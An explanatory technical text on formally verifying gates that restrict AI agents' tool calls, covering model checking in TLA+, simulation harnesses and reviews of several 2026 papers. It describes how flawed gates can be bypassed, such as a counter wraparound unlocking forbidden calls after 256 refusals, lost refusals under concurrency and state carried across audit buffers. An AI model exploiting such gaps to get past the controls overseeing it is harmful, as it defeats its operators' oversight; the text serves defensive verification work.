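The invariant h = min(d, 3) proved the corrected gate safe for sessions of every length, but someone had to think of it. A developer can also cover every length by describing the gate with a model small enough for a program to visit all of its states. This search checks only the model, so the developer also needs a solver to check that the code behaves as the model does.

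### Visiting every state

An explicit-state model checker stores each state it finds as an ordinary value, whereas a bounded model checker describes states with a formula. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial on building such a checker, uses a queue of states waiting for examination and a record of the states already found. The search works as follows:

1. Put the initial states in the queue and in the record.
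2. Take the first state out of the queue and test whether the property holds in it. If not, stop and report a violation.
3. Work out every state that one step can lead to. Add any that are not in the record to both the record and the queue.
4. Go back to step 2 unless the queue is empty.

With this order, the search examines all the states one step from the start before any two steps away, so it first reaches each state by a shortest route. The record also holds each state's predecessor. When the property fails, the checker follows the predecessors back to the start and prints a shortest counterexample. The tutorial's example is the puzzle of measuring 4 gallons of water with a 3-gallon jug and a 5-gallon jug. The property is that no jug ever holds 4 gallons, and the counterexample is the solution to the puzzle.

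TLC is the standard tool of this kind for TLA+, a language that describes a system with logical formulas instead of program instructions. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) introduced TLC and reported that engineers had used it to find errors in the design of a Compaq multiprocessor. To save memory, TLC records a hash of each state instead of the state itself, according to *TLC Model Checker*, a page on the tool's internals. If two states had the same 64-bit hash, TLC would skip the second and could miss a violation. This is very unlikely unless the search covers billions of states, and TLC prints an estimate of the probability when it finishes.

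Since the example gate needs only four values of its counter, a model can replace d with m = min(d, 3). In TLA+:

```
Min(a, b) == IF a < b THEN a ELSE b

Init == m = 0 /\ h = 0

Call(forbidden) ==
    IF forbidden \/ m = 3
    THEN m' = Min(m + 1, 3) /\ h' = Min(h + 1, 3)
    ELSE m' = m /\ h' = h

Next == \E forbidden \in BOOLEAN : Call(forbidden)

P == (h = 3) => (m = 3)
```

The symbols /\, \/ and => mean "and", "or" and "implies", and m' is the value of m after the call. The line for Next allows each call to be either forbidden or clean. Worked out by hand, the search goes like this:

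| State examined | After a clean call | After a forbidden call | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, h = 0 | no change | m = 1, h = 1 (new) | one state |
| m = 1, h = 1 | no change | m = 2, h = 2 (new) | one state |
| m = 2, h = 2 | no change | m = 3, h = 3 (new) | one state |
| m = 3, h = 3 | no change | no change | empty |

The model has four reachable states, and the farthest is three calls from the start. (TLC would give the depth as 4 because it counts the states on a path, not the steps.) P holds in all four states, and no call leads from them to any other state, so P holds in the model after any number of calls.

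### Exhausted searches and depth limits

This result covers sessions of every length because the search continued until its queue was empty. If the developer stopped the same search at a depth of two calls, it would find three states and no violation, but the result would cover only sessions of up to two calls. If the search stopped as soon as it reached depth 3, it would find all four states, but the developer wouldn't know there were no others until the search had also worked out the calls from the last state and found nothing new.

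If the model contains a limit of its own, the queue can empty before TLC has checked every reachable state. TLC accepts constraints, and it doesn't continue from any state that breaks one. Suppose a developer models the faulty gate's counter exactly, including the wraparound, and adds the constraint that d is at most 100. The search is then in effect a bounded check, and it ends with an empty queue and no violation without getting near 255.

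*Pramana* (2026), which describes a protocol for verifying agents' claims, reports searches of this kind. TLC finished searching three models, finding 38,563 distinct states in total. However, a constraint capped the audit trail at six entries, and the trail only grows, so the result doesn't cover longer histories. A search of a larger model found no violation in more than 166 million states, but it ran out of computing resources before finishing, so that model could still have a violation.

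Other models limit the number of times an event can happen. *Anumati* (2026) models the consent that one agent needs before it calls another, and allows up to three changes of policy version, two changes of capability and four adherence events in each period of consent. All nine properties hold in every reachable state, but the paper notes that this does not prove they hold under other limits. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports a search that ran until it found no new states, with 340 states, 419 transitions and a maximum depth of ten. It also notes that its result is not a proof for unbounded programs.

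Limits on the search matter less when the purpose is to find faults, because a counterexample found within the limit is as valid as one from an unlimited search. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses TLC with a limit of 12 operations to generate counterexamples, then tests whether they also occur in real software.

### What each method leaves out

A solver can cover every value of d or of a 64-bit account number at once, but its formula grows with each call, so long sessions take a lot of computation. A finite-state search needs no extra work for longer sessions once no new state appears, but it counts each combination of values as a separate state. A single arbitrary 64-bit account number would give a state up to 2^64 successors, so modelers replace real data with a handful of values.

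A small model also makes it practical to try every order of events. If the model splits each call into a read and a write of the counter, a search can find the lost refusals described earlier:

| Step | Stored counter | h |
|---|---|---|
| Call A reads 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call B reads 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call A writes 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Call B writes 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Call C reads 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Call C writes 2 | 2 | 3 |

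The gate refuses all three forbidden calls, but its counter reads 2. The four-state model misses this fault because each of its steps is a complete call.

A solver can also analyze a TLA+ model directly. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that uses both TLC and Apalache, a checker that translates TLA+ into formulas for an SMT solver. Apalache can handle some models that are too large to search state by state, but it checks only the model, and the deployed program may behave differently.

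Suppose the developer of the faulty gate runs a bounded check of the code and a complete search of the four-state model. The bounded check finds no violation in 100 calls, and the search shows that P holds in the model for sessions of every length. Both results are correct, but the gate still unlocks after 256 refusals. The bounded check stops before the wraparound, and the model has no wraparound because Min(m + 1, 3) never decreases. Even a model that kept the full value of d would miss the fault unless its author added the wraparound explicitly, because integers in TLA+ have no upper limit.

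The developer could truthfully report that the code passed bounded model checking and that an exhaustive search verified the design for every length. Most readers would conclude that the gate is secure.

### Checking that the code follows the model

The two results don't combine because nothing shows that the code takes the same steps as the model. The solver can check this with a harness that makes a single call:

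```c
int main(void) {
    d = nondet_uint8();
    h = nondet_uint8();
    assume(h <= 3);
    bool forbidden = nondet_bool();

    uint8_t m = (d < 3 ? d : 3);      /* the matching model state */
    uint8_t n = h;
    bool refuse = forbidden || m == 3;
    if (refuse) {                     /* one step of the model    */
        if (m < 3) m = m + 1;
        if (n < 3) n = n + 1;
    }

    bool allowed = gate(forbidden);   /* one step of the code     */
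    assert(allowed == !refuse);
    assert((d < 3 ? d : 3) == m && h == n);
}
```

The harness starts the code in an arbitrary state, computes the matching state of the model, and makes the same call to both. The assertions require both to return the same verdict and end in matching states. This simulation check proves that the model has a matching step for every step of the code.

The corrected gate passes for the same reason that it preserves the invariant h = min(d, 3).

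The faulty gate fails when d is 255. It refuses the call and sets d to 0, so the matching model state would have m = 0, but the model's step leaves m at 3. The harness covers 2,048 combinations of d, h and the type of call, and only the eight with d = 255 fail. As with the invariant, the solver needs only one call to find them.

### Why the combination covers every length

For each state s of the code, let α(s) be the matching state of the model. For the example gate, α(d, h) = (min(d, 3), h). P holds in sessions of every length if four conditions are true:

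- **Start:** α maps every initial state of the code to an initial state of the model.
- **Step:** whenever a call can take the code from s to s′, the model has a step from α(s) to α(s′).
- **Search:** a search has visited every reachable state of the model, and the model's version of P holds in all of them.
- **Property:** if the model's version of P holds in α(s), then P holds in s.

The proof is by induction. Before the first call, the code's state matches a state that the search visited. If this is true before a call, the Step condition makes it true afterward, because a complete search has also visited every state one step away from a visited state. Every state the code enters therefore matches a visited one, and by the last two conditions P always holds. The faulty gate meets every condition except Step.

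This method also produces an invariant. In all four states that the search visited, h equals m, so the matching states of the code are exactly those in which h = min(d, 3). The developer had to choose α but didn't have to work out the invariant. That saves little effort for such a small gate, but for a gate with many interacting approvals and quotas, deciding which details don't matter may be much easier than writing one condition that describes every reachable state.

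The method works equally well with a 64-bit counter. The model still has four states, and the solver still checks one call, though the addition is now 64 bits wide. If the gate stops the counter at its maximum, a plain bounded proof would have to cover about 1.8 × 10^19 calls.

If the 64-bit counter wraps around instead, the simulation check fails at the largest value. The developer can accept this gap in the proof, since the counter would take about 585 billion years to wrap at one refused call per second, or complete the proof by making the counter stop at its maximum.

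The Step condition has to cover everything that can change the gate's state. If another function sets d to 0 when a user logs in, the harness must call that function too, or the check will pass without covering it. The harness also makes only one call at a time. If the deployed gate can process two calls at once, its steps are the individual reads and writes, and the model must include those too.

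The harness assumes that h is at most 3. This assumption is justified because h starts at 0 and the last assertion shows that each call keeps it within the limit.

### Choosing what to leave out of the model

The model must allow everything the code can do, and it may allow other behavior too. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) showed how to build such a model directly from a program, without first constructing the full set of states.

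If the model allows more behavior than the code does, the search can report violations that the code never produces. Suppose a simpler model records only whether the gate is open (d below 3) or locked. When an open gate refuses a call, the model has to allow the gate either to stay open or to lock, because it doesn't record the value of d. The search then finds a run in which the gate has refused three calls and is still open. Replaying those calls on the corrected gate shows that d is 3, which means the gate is locked and the alarm is false. Splitting "open" into the values 0, 1 and 2 removes the false alarm and gives the earlier four-state model.

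In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this cycle of searching, testing whether the counterexample is real, and adding detail when it is not. They noted that people had typically chosen what to leave out by hand, which took considerable insight.

Replaying counterexamples also links a model to a program, but more weakly. *AgentRFC* (2026) uses TLC to check 11 security invariants of agent protocols separately, then replays each counterexample against a live implementation. This can confirm that a fault in the model exists in the real software. But if the model has no faults, there is no counterexample to replay, so this method would not reveal the wraparound in the example gate.

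### AID-Guard

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) deals with requests whose outcome is unknown. For example, a user approves one reimbursement email and the gate allows it, but the email provider's reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get two emails. AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved while the outcome is uncertain. It frees the approval, or transfers it to a single replacement request, only after the provider confirms that the first request had no effect and will be rejected if it arrives late.

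Tong and colleagues searched two finite models of this design. The first covers the steps from an approval to permission for one action, and has 199 reachable states and 1,375 transitions at depth 6. The second covers sending, retries, crashes and recovery, and has 312 states and 7,192 transitions at depth 8. In the second model, no reachable state allows a completed action to be treated as if it never happened.

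The paper doesn't establish whether these searches ran out of new states. It describes the counts as exhaustive for the bounded models, which suggests that they did. But it also calls the depths of 6 and 8 "bounds", which suggests that the searches stopped there, and it never reports an empty queue. Repeating the searches one step deeper would show whether they were complete, because the counts would then stay at 199 and 312. Without that information, the results support a claim only about runs of up to 6 and 8 steps.

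Even complete searches would cover only one approval and its possible replacement. The paper makes no claim about arbitrary numbers of users, providers or simultaneous requests, and calls its general arguments proof sketches.

No simulation check links the models to the prototype, which is written in Python with an SQLite database. Tong and colleagues instead tested the prototype, for example by simulating crashes before and after six kinds of database update. They also ran 210 trials with the payment company Stripe's test service, and all had the expected outcome. In another test, an attacker had full control of the agent's requests, and AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks while allowing all 44 matching legitimate requests. However, the strictest configuration interfered with ordinary work. With one language model, the agent completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without the gate.

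### Budgets that agents delegate

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that divide a budget among other agents. Suppose a user authorizes two payments, and a coordinating agent lets workers A and B make one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and takes back A's share. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

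Zhu and Wang's protocol never treats a timeout as proof that a payment failed. The share stays reserved until authenticated evidence shows whether the payment succeeded, even if this means the share can never be used.

The researchers' main TLA+ model has two units of budget, two actors and two generations of permissions, and includes crashes, timeouts and late payments. TLC explored all 16,592 distinct reachable states, to a depth of 29, and found no violation, so the result covers runs of every length for a system of this size. When they changed the model to give refunds after a timeout, TLC found a violation at depth 4.

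A separate search program in JavaScript also found 16,592 states. It reported a depth of 28, one less than TLC, probably because it counts the steps on a path while TLC counts the states. Zhu and Wang caution that equal totals don't prove that the programs visited the same states.

The main model gives each unit of budget exactly one location, so it cannot represent a unit that two agents hold at once. Its check that the total stays constant is therefore weak evidence against duplication, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge. A second model can represent duplicates, and TLC checked all 21 of its reachable states without finding any. For budgets of other sizes, Zhu and Wang rely on proofs by hand. These proofs assume, among other things, that every payment goes through a gateway that recognizes repeated requests and can reliably report what happened to each request.

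Zhu and Wang also prove a theorem about when these results hold for a real program. Its central requirement is the Step condition, except that a step of the program may also leave the model's state unchanged. This exception is necessary because some events, such as receiving a duplicate message, do not affect the budget.

Zhu and Wang have not proved that their prototype meets this requirement. They ran it through ten schedules of crashes, lost replies and late payments, killing its processes nine times, and an independent checker found no violations. Those runs cover only ten of the possible orders of events. Zhu and Wang say a production system would need a proof for each handler, the code that processes one kind of request or event.

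## What have published checks of agent gates established?

Four publications from 2026 either examine something closer to a running gate than Zhu and Wang's models of budgets or present a tool for checking one. The people who built each gate or tool also reported the results.

### One function with twelve inputs

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a gate that runs as a separate process, out of the agent's reach. Both work at ARYA Labs, which develops the gate. Every action with outside effects needs the kernel's approval, and four checkpoints on the way to the kernel can each block the action. They set out to prove that the gate fails closed, meaning an action doesn't go ahead if the kernel is unreachable or returns an error.

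One of the checkpoints is a circuit breaker, client software that stops sending requests to a failing service. Normally the breaker is closed and requests go through. After failures it opens and refuses every request until a cooldown period ends. It then becomes half-open and lets through one probe request at a time to test whether the service has recovered.

A Rust function called gate_decision permits or refuses a request based on three inputs: the breaker's state, whether the cooldown has ended, and whether a probe is under way.

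| Breaker state | Cooldown ended? | Probe under way? | Can the function permit the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | either | either | yes |
| Open | no | either | no |
| Open | yes | either | yes |
| Half-open | either | no | yes |
| Half-open | either | yes | no |

Dobrin and Chmiel wrote four Kani harnesses with arbitrary inputs, and Kani verified all four. The function has no loop, so no bound limits the check, and the result is complete for a single decision. Three states and two yes-or-no inputs give only 12 possible cases, so an ordinary test of all 12 would establish the same thing. The project includes such a test for developers who don't have Kani.

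One strength of the check is that it covers the exact function the deployed program calls, not a separate model that could differ from it. But that function is a small part of the gate. It decides whether a request may go to the kernel, not whether the policy allows the action. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they have tested but not proved the code that evaluates policies, signs approvals and keeps the log.

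The proof also assumes that the function's inputs are correct. Another function, before_call, computes two of them from the system clock and the state of a lock. If before_call wrongly reports that the cooldown has ended, gate_decision will behave as specified but permit a request that the breaker should have refused. If two threads could both read "no probe under way" before either recorded its own probe, both requests would go through. Kani could not find such a race because it assumes that the code runs sequentially.

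The proof also doesn't cover sequences of decisions. Code outside the function determines whether the breaker opens after enough failures. A breaker that never opened would pass all four harnesses, because the function is allowed to permit anything while the breaker is closed. A wrong permit wouldn't approve an action by itself, since the client software should also reject errors and forged replies from the kernel. Six tests check this client behaviour, but no proof covers it.

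The proofs do not settle whether the gate fails closed under heavy load, though Dobrin and Chmiel write that they do. The proofs assume that the breaker receives accurate information about whether the kernel is reachable, and Dobrin and Chmiel list as an open question whether it still does when overloaded.

### A theorem about the model, and nine differences in production

Dobrin and Chmiel also used Z3 to prove a theorem about a logical model of the gate:

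```
(gate_ok ∧ fail_closed_config) → (allow ∧ ¬transport_error)
```

Z3 found no state of the model in which a gate with the fail-closed setting lets an action through when the decision was not "allow" or a communication error occurred.

An "if … then" statement is also true when its "if" part never happens, so the result could be vacuous. Dobrin and Chmiel tested for this by using Z3 to check whether the model can reach a fail-open configuration, and it can. This shows that the assumption about the setting excludes something, but not that a gate with the fail-closed setting ever lets an action through. A model in which such a gate refused everything would satisfy the theorem and could still pass the test. A better test would check whether gate_ok and fail_closed_config can be true together. The paper mentions further non-vacuity proofs for individual gates but doesn't give their formulas.

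Testing provides the most informative evidence about the rest of the code. The kernel was originally written in Python. Before switching to the Rust version, the developers sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions and compared the signed approvals, which matched byte for byte except in four fields, including the time of issue. Both versions also rejected all 17 classes of attack with the same error codes.

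After the switch, a daily job began replaying the full set of test requests against the live Rust program. Its first run found nine differences that the developers had missed in earlier checks of only a sample of the requests. Some concerned the stated reason for a refusal or the handling of malformed requests. Others fell under "decision drift", which suggests the two versions gave different verdicts. The developers traced the differences to faults in request handling, out-of-date expected results, and real errors in the Rust code, but they don't say how many had each cause.

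These findings don't contradict the Kani result, since none of the reported categories concerns the circuit breaker, but they show how much of a gate's behaviour can lie outside a verified function. The developers also report no bypasses in 6,240 attack requests, but no outside team has yet tested a live deployment.

### A search that runs the gate's own code

A gate with quotas has to be checked over sequences of calls, because an early call can use up a permission that a later call needs. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a gate for this situation. The gate's core is a Lean program, so machine-checked proofs can be written about the same functions that decide on live calls. The proofs don't cover the Python code around the core, which translates policies and runs the tools.

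In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. Its six tools read the report, remove the confidential fields, look up Alice's record in a directory, extract her address, read unrelated content, and send a message. The message must come from the tool that removes the confidential fields, the address must match the one in the directory, and a reviewer must approve the exact message.

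The analyzer runs the gate's Lean functions on every sequence of events up to a bound. An event is a call that the gate admits or an approval by the reviewer. The analyzer replaces the real tools with a list of possible results that the developer supplies. The developer also defines which states are bad, such as one with a second send, and which are useful, such as a proper delivery. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that a completed search finds every state that the model can reach within the bound, and no others.

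If the search finds a bad state, the analyzer returns the sequence that leads to it. Otherwise it gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BOUNDED_SAFE | No bad state within the bound, and at least one useful one |
| VACUOUS | No bad state within the bound, but no useful one either |
| UNSUPPORTED | The analyzer can't handle the input |
| INCONCLUSIVE | The search hit an error or ran out of time or budget |

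In the report example, a delivery takes at least six events: reading the report, removing the confidential fields, looking up Alice, extracting her address, getting approval and sending. With a bound of four or five, the agent cannot finish the task, so the absence of a bad send is not evidence that the gate works. The VACUOUS verdict flags this, whereas a tool that only searched for violations would have reported both results as clean.

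### What the search costs

With a bound of six, the search takes less than a second. Two more events increase the time nearly two hundredfold:

| Permitted sends | Bound | Nodes visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 66,575 | 0.8 seconds | BOUNDED_SAFE |
| 1 | 8 | 12,334,711 | 154 seconds | BOUNDED_SAFE |
| 2 | 8 | 12,334,747 | 159 seconds | Violation |

At this rate of growth, a bound of ten would take about eight hours, but the median session that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded had 25 tool calls. The analyzer treats each sequence of events separately, even when two sequences lead to the same state, so it cannot stop early when no new state appears, as TLC does. An earlier version that kept the whole search tree in memory reached its limit of 250,000 nodes at a bound of seven. The current version needs only about 35 megabytes, but Shivakumar and colleagues conclude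 that running time still limits the method to small workflows.

The last row shows why the bound matters even for a short task. Raising the send quota to two lets the agent send the report twice, with a fresh approval each time. The second send adds two events, an approval and the send itself, so the shortest violation has eight events and a search with a bound of seven would have missed it. The higher quota added only 36 nodes to a search of more than 12 million.

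The report policy originally required the message to be public but didn't restrict where it came from. In trials with live language models, agents proposed five sends whose content came from the wrong source, and the original policy would have admitted them. The researchers then added the rule about the message's origin, which rejects all five. With that rule alone, the agent can still run an attacker's text through the tool that removes confidential fields and send the result. Another rule, about that tool's input, prevents this.

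### The bounded exclusion theorem

Shivakumar and colleagues also translate part of their policy language into formulas for Z3. The translated part excludes approvals, rules about a value's origin and rules about earlier calls, so it cannot express the complete report policy. For each length from 1 to b, Z3 searches for a violation among sequences with that many admitted calls. The bounded exclusion theorem states that if Z3 returns UNSAT for every length, no real execution with at most b admitted calls violates the requirement.

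The theorem requires, among other things, that calls arrive one at a time and that the requirement dep
only on the admitted calls and their results, so that leaving out refused calls makes no difference. A refusal therefore doesn't change the gate's state, and an agent cannot get past the bound by making many forbidden calls. But this premise also excludes the example gate, whose counter goes up with every refusal.

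The hardest premise to justify is outcome coverage, which requires the developer's list to include every result that each tool can return and every error that can end the run. If the list for the directory contains only Alice's correct address, the formula has no run in which the directory returns a malformed record, or a different address the second time, so UNSAT doesn't show how the gate handles those cases. A developer may be able to list every outcome for a small local service, but the list for an outside company's service is partly a guess, and an update to the service can make it wrong.

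A list can also allow combinations of results that the real service could never produce, even though each result may be possible by itself. The solver might then report a violation that cannot happen. The researchers therefore replay each violation by making exactly the same calls to the tools, and report it only if the tools return the same results. As with *AgentRFC*, replay can confirm a violation but not a finding of no violations.

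Lean has checked the proof about the search, but only the quota part of the proof that the Z3 formulas match the gate. The rest of that proof is handwritten, and nobody has proved that the program generating the formulas is correct for every input. In all 126 runs on the example applications, a direct search of the call sequences finished before Z3 did, which is plausible for models with so few choices at each step.

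### Certificates for every length

Agenra also has a separate check for policy revisions, which applies to call sequences of any length. It tries to prove that the new policy still allows every sequence the old one allowed.

This isn't obvious even when the revision only widens permissions. Suppose a policy's first permission allows one deletion of file B and its second allows one deletion of file A. The gate counts each call against the first permission that fits. The developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If an agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission, and the gate refuses a later call to delete B. The old policy would have allowed both calls. The new policy also lets the agent delete A twice.

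To certify a policy revision, Lean checks that whenever the old policy can count a call against some permission, the new policy can too, and that the old and new usage counts remain suitably related afterward. This matches the policies step by step, as a simulation check does, so induction extends the result to call sequences of any finite length. The check takes about a tenth of a second.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the check on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. A separate program explored every admitted sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all the old workflows and 30 did not. The check certified all 21 and none of the 30. The researchers note that these revisions aren't a representative sample. They also certified a revision from a real project, the app builder Dyad, which had raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. Their model of Dyad is only approximate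 because it doesn't refund the quota when a message fails or reset it after a time, as Dyad does.

A certificate shows that every old workflow still works, but it is not evidence of safety. Raising the send quota in the report example from one to two gets a certificate, even though the agent can now send the report twice. In that example, the guarantee that old workflows still work covers every length, but the search for forbidden sends stops at eight events.

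### A hundred calls in a paper and eight in the code

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) claims that combining a bounded check with a check at run time covers sessions of any length. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In Metere's scheme, each skill has a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a website. Metere, who runs a consulting company, also wrote enclawed, the framework that implements the scheme.

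The bounded check concerns the requirement that changes to the outside world correspond exactly to approved entries in the audit log. The formula describes a violation in which something changed but the log has no approved call for it. In a worked example, Metere reports that Z3 returned UNSAT within a few seconds for sessions of up to 100 calls.

The released software lists the possible sequences of calls and tests each one instead of using Z3. Each call has one option for every declared capability and one for anything undeclared, so a skill with c declared capabilities has (c + 1)^k sequences of k calls. Metere describes this as practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million sequences.

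The skill in the worked example has three capabilities, which gives 65,536 sequences for eight calls and 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, for 100 calls. Enumerating the sequences for 100 calls at a billion per second would take around 5 × 10^43 years. A solver might still handle 100 calls, but a reader can't reproduce the reported result with the released enumerator and would need to build the Z3 version.

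Once a skill has passed this check and two others, the framework stops asking the user to approve the skill's irreversible actions, as long as they fall within the declared capabilities.

The most concrete finding came from one of the other checks, a scan of the skill's script, which showed that the script wrote files to a cache folder without this being declared in the manifest. Metere's theorem about this method assumes an analysis that never misses an effect, but the released version searches scripts for text patterns.

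### Does a check at each flush cover the rest?

The framework collects calls in a buffer, which typically holds about 100, and empties ("flushes") it at intervals. At each flush, it compares the log with the changes that have occurred. Metere argues that this makes a bound of 100 sufficient, because the solver would find any violation that fits into one buffer and the run-time check would catch any longer one at the flush.

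The comparison at the flush looks for changes with no matching approval, so it can detect a violation only after the change has happened. Metere's companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), does call for prevention elsewhere in the framework, where the gate should refuse any irreversible call that lacks an explicit, logged decision. Delaying irreversible calls until the flush could prevent some harm, but only from calls that pass through the buffer, and a change that is missing from the log may well have bypassed the buffer.

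Detection is still useful because the framework can end the session and alert someone, but the framework cannot recall a sent email or payment. Detection also depends on the framework recording every change, and an upload to an outside server may leave no trace on the machine.

The argument has another gap, which is the state in which each new buffer begins. The bounded check starts from the beginning of a session. If the gate keeps its state after a flush, the second buffer begins wherever the first one ended. Suppose the faulty example gate runs with a buffer of 100 calls, and an agent makes only forbidden calls:

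| Buffer | Calls | d at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 101 to 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 201 to 300 | 200 |

A check of 100 calls from d = 0 covers only the first row. The third buffer starts at d = 200, so its 56th call takes d from 255 to 0, and a clean 57th call goes through. The violation occurs within a single buffer, but the check missed it because it covered only a buffer that starts at d = 0.

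The run-time check wouldn't catch this either, because it tests whether the log is accurate, not whether the gate should have allowed a call. The gate allowed the 257th call, the log records that approval, and the change matches the log entry.

For a gate that stores nothing between calls, checking one of the 100 calls would be enough. For a gate that does store something, a developer could repair the argument by resetting all state at each flush, with the drawbacks described earlier for capped sessions. The developer could instead start the check from every state that satisfies some invariant and show that the invariant holds again at the end of the buffer, which would be a proof by induction with one buffer as its step.

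Metere also words his main theorem too broadly. He concludes that the manifest declares every capability in a session's record, but he defines the record to include refused calls. A single refused request for an undeclared capability therefore makes the conclusion false as written. His argument supports the narrower claim that no call with an undeclared capability takes effect.

### Checking a policy

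The fourth publication, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), announces a tool that checks policies rather than the programs that enforce them. The tool is a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing rules about requests. Developers use CEL, for example, to decide which workloads may run on a Kubernetes cluster. Google presents the verifier as a safeguard for policies that AI agents write or edit. A developer could also use CEL for the rules in an agent's gate.

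The verifier translates a policy into a formula and passes it to Z3. It can check whether a condition holds for every input, whether two versions of a rule always agree, and whether a policy satisfies an invariant, which consists of assumptions about the request and an assertion about the verdict. In one of Google's examples, the invariant is that the policy refuses any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The verifier finds a violation because an earlier rule admits any privileged request to the production system without checking for approval.

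Comparing two versions of a rule is useful when an agent rewrites it. In another example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. The rewritten version leaves out a pair of parentheses, and the verifier reports that it also allows port 443 outside production. Tests that tried only production requests would have missed this.

The verifier has a depth setting for its bounded model checking, which limits how far the solver goes into nested data, such as lists inside lists, rather than the number of calls. Google describes the tool as giving mathematical certainty over infinitely many inputs, which is reasonable for a rule about port numbers. For a rule about nested lists, a clean result may hold only up to the chosen depth, and Google doesn't explain in its announcement which verdict the verifier gives when the data could go deeper.

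CEL policies can also call functions that developers add. The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a function it has no description of, because the violation might not be real. An automated pipeline that blocks only policies with reported violations would let such a policy through, so someone needs to review these verdicts. Google guarantees that every reported violation is a real bug, but its announcement gives only examples, not measurements of accuracy or speed.

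### What a policy check leaves unsaid about the code

A policy takes facts about a request and returns a verdict. A proof about the policy doesn't cover the code around it, which has to collect those facts, run the policy, enforce the verdict and update the gate's memory.

The rule in the example gate would be one line of CEL:

```
!forbidden && refusals < 3
```

A developer could have the verifier assume that refusals is at least 3 and assert that the policy's result is false. This assertion always holds, as is easy to see by hand, but checking it would miss the fault in the gate, which would set refusals from its 8-bit counter, d. After 256 refusals d is 0, so the policy receives a count of 0 and correctly allows a clean call.

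The code can go wrong in other ways. It might look up an approval for a different request, treat an error in the policy as permission, or load an older version of the policy than the one the developer checked. One tool might run without any policy check.

The four publications differ in how closely the object they check is tied to a running gate:

| Check | What the tool analyzed | Link to the running gate |
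|---|---|---|
| Dobrin and Chmiel, Kani | One Rust function | The gate calls this function |
| Dobrin and Chmiel, Z3 | A model of the gate | No proof that the code follows the model |
| Shivakumar and colleagues, search | Lean functions, with listed tool results | The gate runs the same functions |
| Shivakumar and colleagues, Z3 | Formulas for part of the policy language | A mostly handwritten proof, and tests |
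| Metere, Z3 | A model of the calls, gate and log | No proof that the code follows the model |
| Google, Z3 | A policy | Depends on the code that applies the policy |

A developer can use a policy proof when checking the code by treating the proved invariant as a contract, much as ESBMC does for functions. The harness replaces the policy with a stub that returns false whenever refusals is at least 3 and may return anything otherwise. The harness then makes one call from an arbitrary state that satisfies h = min(d, 3) and asserts that the condition still holds afterward. The assertion holds for the corrected gate, whatever other rules the policy contains, but fails for the faulty gate at d = 255, revealing the error that the policy check could not detect.

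## What can make a clean result wrong or empty?

Suppose the developer of the faulty example gate runs the one-call check of h = min(d, 3), and the checker reports a failure at d = 255. The developer decides that no session will ever contain that many refusals and adds a line to the harness:

```c
assume(d < 255);
```

The check now passes, and the checker has made no error, because one call preserves the condition from every state the assumptions allow. But the gate still unlocks after 256 refusals.

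One remedy is for the harness to assert after the call whatever it assumed about the gate's state before the call. If `assert(d < 255)` is its last line, the harness fails again, because a refusal at d = 254 increases d to 255.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose the developer wants to check only the locked gate, but types assume(h == 3 && d < 3) instead of assume(h == 3 && d >= 3). No state satisfies both this assumption and h = min(d, 3), so every assertion passes, even for a gate that allows every call.

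### Testing whether a check can fail

A reachability check detects the contradiction. The developer adds an always-false assertion just after the assumptions and expects it to fail. If it passes, no run reaches that line, and every later assertion is vacuous. A second such assertion at the end of the harness shows whether any run gets that far.

This test doesn't expose assume(d < 255), because that assumption still leaves 255 of the 256 states that satisfy the invariant. The developer could test whether the harness ever makes a call at d = 255, but would think to do so only if they already suspected that value. Choosing the wrong target for a test is easy, as Dobrin and Chmiel's non-vacuity test for the Unfireable Safety Kernel showed.

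Seeded faults test the property as well as the assumptions. The developer puts a deliberate bug into a copy of the gate and runs the check, which should fail. Deleting the line d = d + 1 makes the check of P fail after three refusals. But if the developer changes d >= 3 to d >= 4, the check passes, even though the gate now allows a clean call after three refusals. P still holds because it compares two counters and does not include the verdict.

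The developer can fix this by asserting the rule itself inside the 100-call loop:

```c
bool locked = (h == 3);
bool allowed = gate(nondet_bool());
assert(!(locked && allowed));
```

This assertion fails for both deliberate bugs at the fourth call.

### Harnesses in real projects

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* measures how developers make these choices in 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects, half of which use CBMC and half Kani. The researchers classified the properties with help from a language model, measured the harnesses with scripts, and reran every check. About 97 percent finished, with a median time of 0.62 seconds. None found a property violation, and two failed only their unwinding assertions.

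The median harness is seven lines long. Thirty-seven percent of the checks contain no assumptions about their inputs. A little over half set a loop bound. Among those, the median of each check's largest bound is only 2, and the highest is 1,515.

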